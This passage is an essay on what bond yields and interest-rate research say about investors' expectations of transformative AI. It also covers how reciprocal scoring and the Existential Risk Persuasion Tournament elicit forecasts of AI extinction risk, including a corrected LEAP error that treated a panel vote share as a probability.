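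Halperin hasn't changed his mind. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, he said the 30-year real rate of 2.75% was the highest in at least 20 years but still within the normal range. He uses interest rates as a rough check to rule out that investors expect something like 30% growth soon. He admits it would be hard to tell from rates whether investors expected 5%.

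A more direct method is to measure how bond yields move when news about AI arrives. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) looked at 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around them, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which Metaculus users expected AGI sooner. In a simple version of the standard model, the average release would have had to lower either expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the annual chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or an economy in which nobody lacks anything) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the reduction in the annual chance of an extreme outcome adds up to 2.9 points. Investors would have had to start with an estimate of at least 2.9% a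 year and then lower it as AI improved, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi call the magnitudes surprisingly large and turn to other explanations.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, found much the same with a different measure. They estimate that the "natural" real interest rate, the level that would prevail once temporary shocks had faded, has risen by about a percentage point since 2020. On days around AI news, it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. Government budget news explained about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle.

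Economists can explain a fall in interest rates, but only by giving up the simple link between AI and higher rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) carries the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca in which growth jumps from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate drops to nearly zero. In that model, the gains go to people who own risky assets, and those who hold safe bonds may end up poorer and want to save more. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) used a different model, in which households compete to own wealth before transformative AI arrives, and found strong upward pressure on rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If it brings new goods that people badly want, such as a cure for ageing, they may save for them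 however rich they expect to be.

If reasonable models disagree about whether interest rates should go up or down, a low rate can't be strong evidence against early AI. It is better evidence against early extinction, since Maresca's owners of capital would be dead too. But it shows only that the people who move the most money aren't acting as if they expect to die soon, whether they have thought about the question carefully or not at all.

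A pessimist about AI can profit in the bond market by betting that real interest rates will rise, because the bet pays when other investors change their minds, before anyone knows whether they were right to. Anyone who made this bet in January 2023 has made money by now, even if AI did not cause the rise.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Ezra Karger, Tetlock and two co-authors turned that idea into a scoring method in their 2021 paper *Reciprocal Scoring*. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups that can't talk to each other. Everyone gives a probability, and those who come closest to the other group's median get the reward. If you think the others are competent and trying to get the answer right, your best guess about the truth is also your best guess about their median, so you have a reason to think hard and report what you find, even if the event is centuries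 away.

The first test of the method used questions that did resolve. Forecasters rewarded for matching other people's forecasts were about as accurate as those rewarded for being right. In a second study, two separate groups estimated how many lives various Covid-19 policies would save, and produced similar numbers. The first result is more convincing, because the second shows only agreement, which the method rewards. But the first result comes from questions on which evidence was available and forecasters could expect others to find it.

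Forecasters know in advance that they disagree about AI extinction. Suppose Farid believes the probability is 20% but expects the other group's median to be 2%. If the penalty is the squared distance from that median, he expects a penalty of 0.0324 for saying 20% and none for saying 2%. So he says 2%, and nobody learns that he believes 20%. If everyone reports the median they expect, the answer stays at 2% because everyone expects 2%. The same would happen if everyone expected 0.01% or 40%.

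The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament reduced this problem by scoring only forecasters' predictions of other people's answers. Farid could therefore give 20% as his own forecast without being penalized, but he also wouldn't be rewarded for getting it right.

The organisers could then look at the beliefs of the participants who were best at predicting others. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, these participants gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, including AI, where the gap among experts was 3% against 12%. One explanation is that people who understand others' reasoning are better judges in general, in which case we should trust their lower numbers more.

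Another explanation is that they were typical. Suppose seven people put a risk at 1%, three put it at 20%, and each assumes the others think as they do. The seven predict the median perfectly and the three miss it by 19 points. The seven look far more perceptive, although none of the ten knows anything about the others. To separate the explanations, researchers could compare people who hold the *same* view of the risk, and check whether those who predict others well also do better on questions that resolve. The 2030 questions will let them do this.

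Reciprocal scoring also can't remove an error that everyone shares. When the institute asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in so many") instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute thought the format affected the tournament's participants less, but nobody had tested that. If it affected them all equally, the people who best predicted the others' forecasts would have been rewarded for repeating the error.

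### A vote share is not a probability

Questions about other people's answers are also easy to misreport. LEAP asked its experts *what percentage of the panel* would choose the rapid scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. The average expert answered 23%, which the institute announced in 2025 as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. A reader noticed the mistake, titotal explained it in detail, and the institute corrected its report.

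Someone who predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. In the same way, an expert could answer 23% for at least two quite different reasons:

- The expert is sure that 2030 will look moderate, and that about a quarter of the panel will call it rapid anyway. The chance that a majority picks "rapid" is then close to zero.
- The expert expects a unanimous vote, and sees a 23% chance that it will be for "rapid". Only in this case is the original wording right.

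The chance of a majority for "rapid" could be as high as 46%, if the expert thinks the vote will either split evenly or contain no votes for "rapid". The weights used earlier to combine LEAP's scenarios into one risk estimate come from this question, so they are less reliable than they look. If the true weight on rapid progress were 46% instead of 23%, and the rest went to slow progress, the chance of catastrophe by 2050 would be 2.8%. If all the weight went to slow progress, it would be 1%.

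The remedy is to ask for the probability that more than half of the panel will choose a scenario. LEAP's question about AGI in spring 2026 took roughly this form, so its 80% can be read as a probability, though only of what the panel will say.
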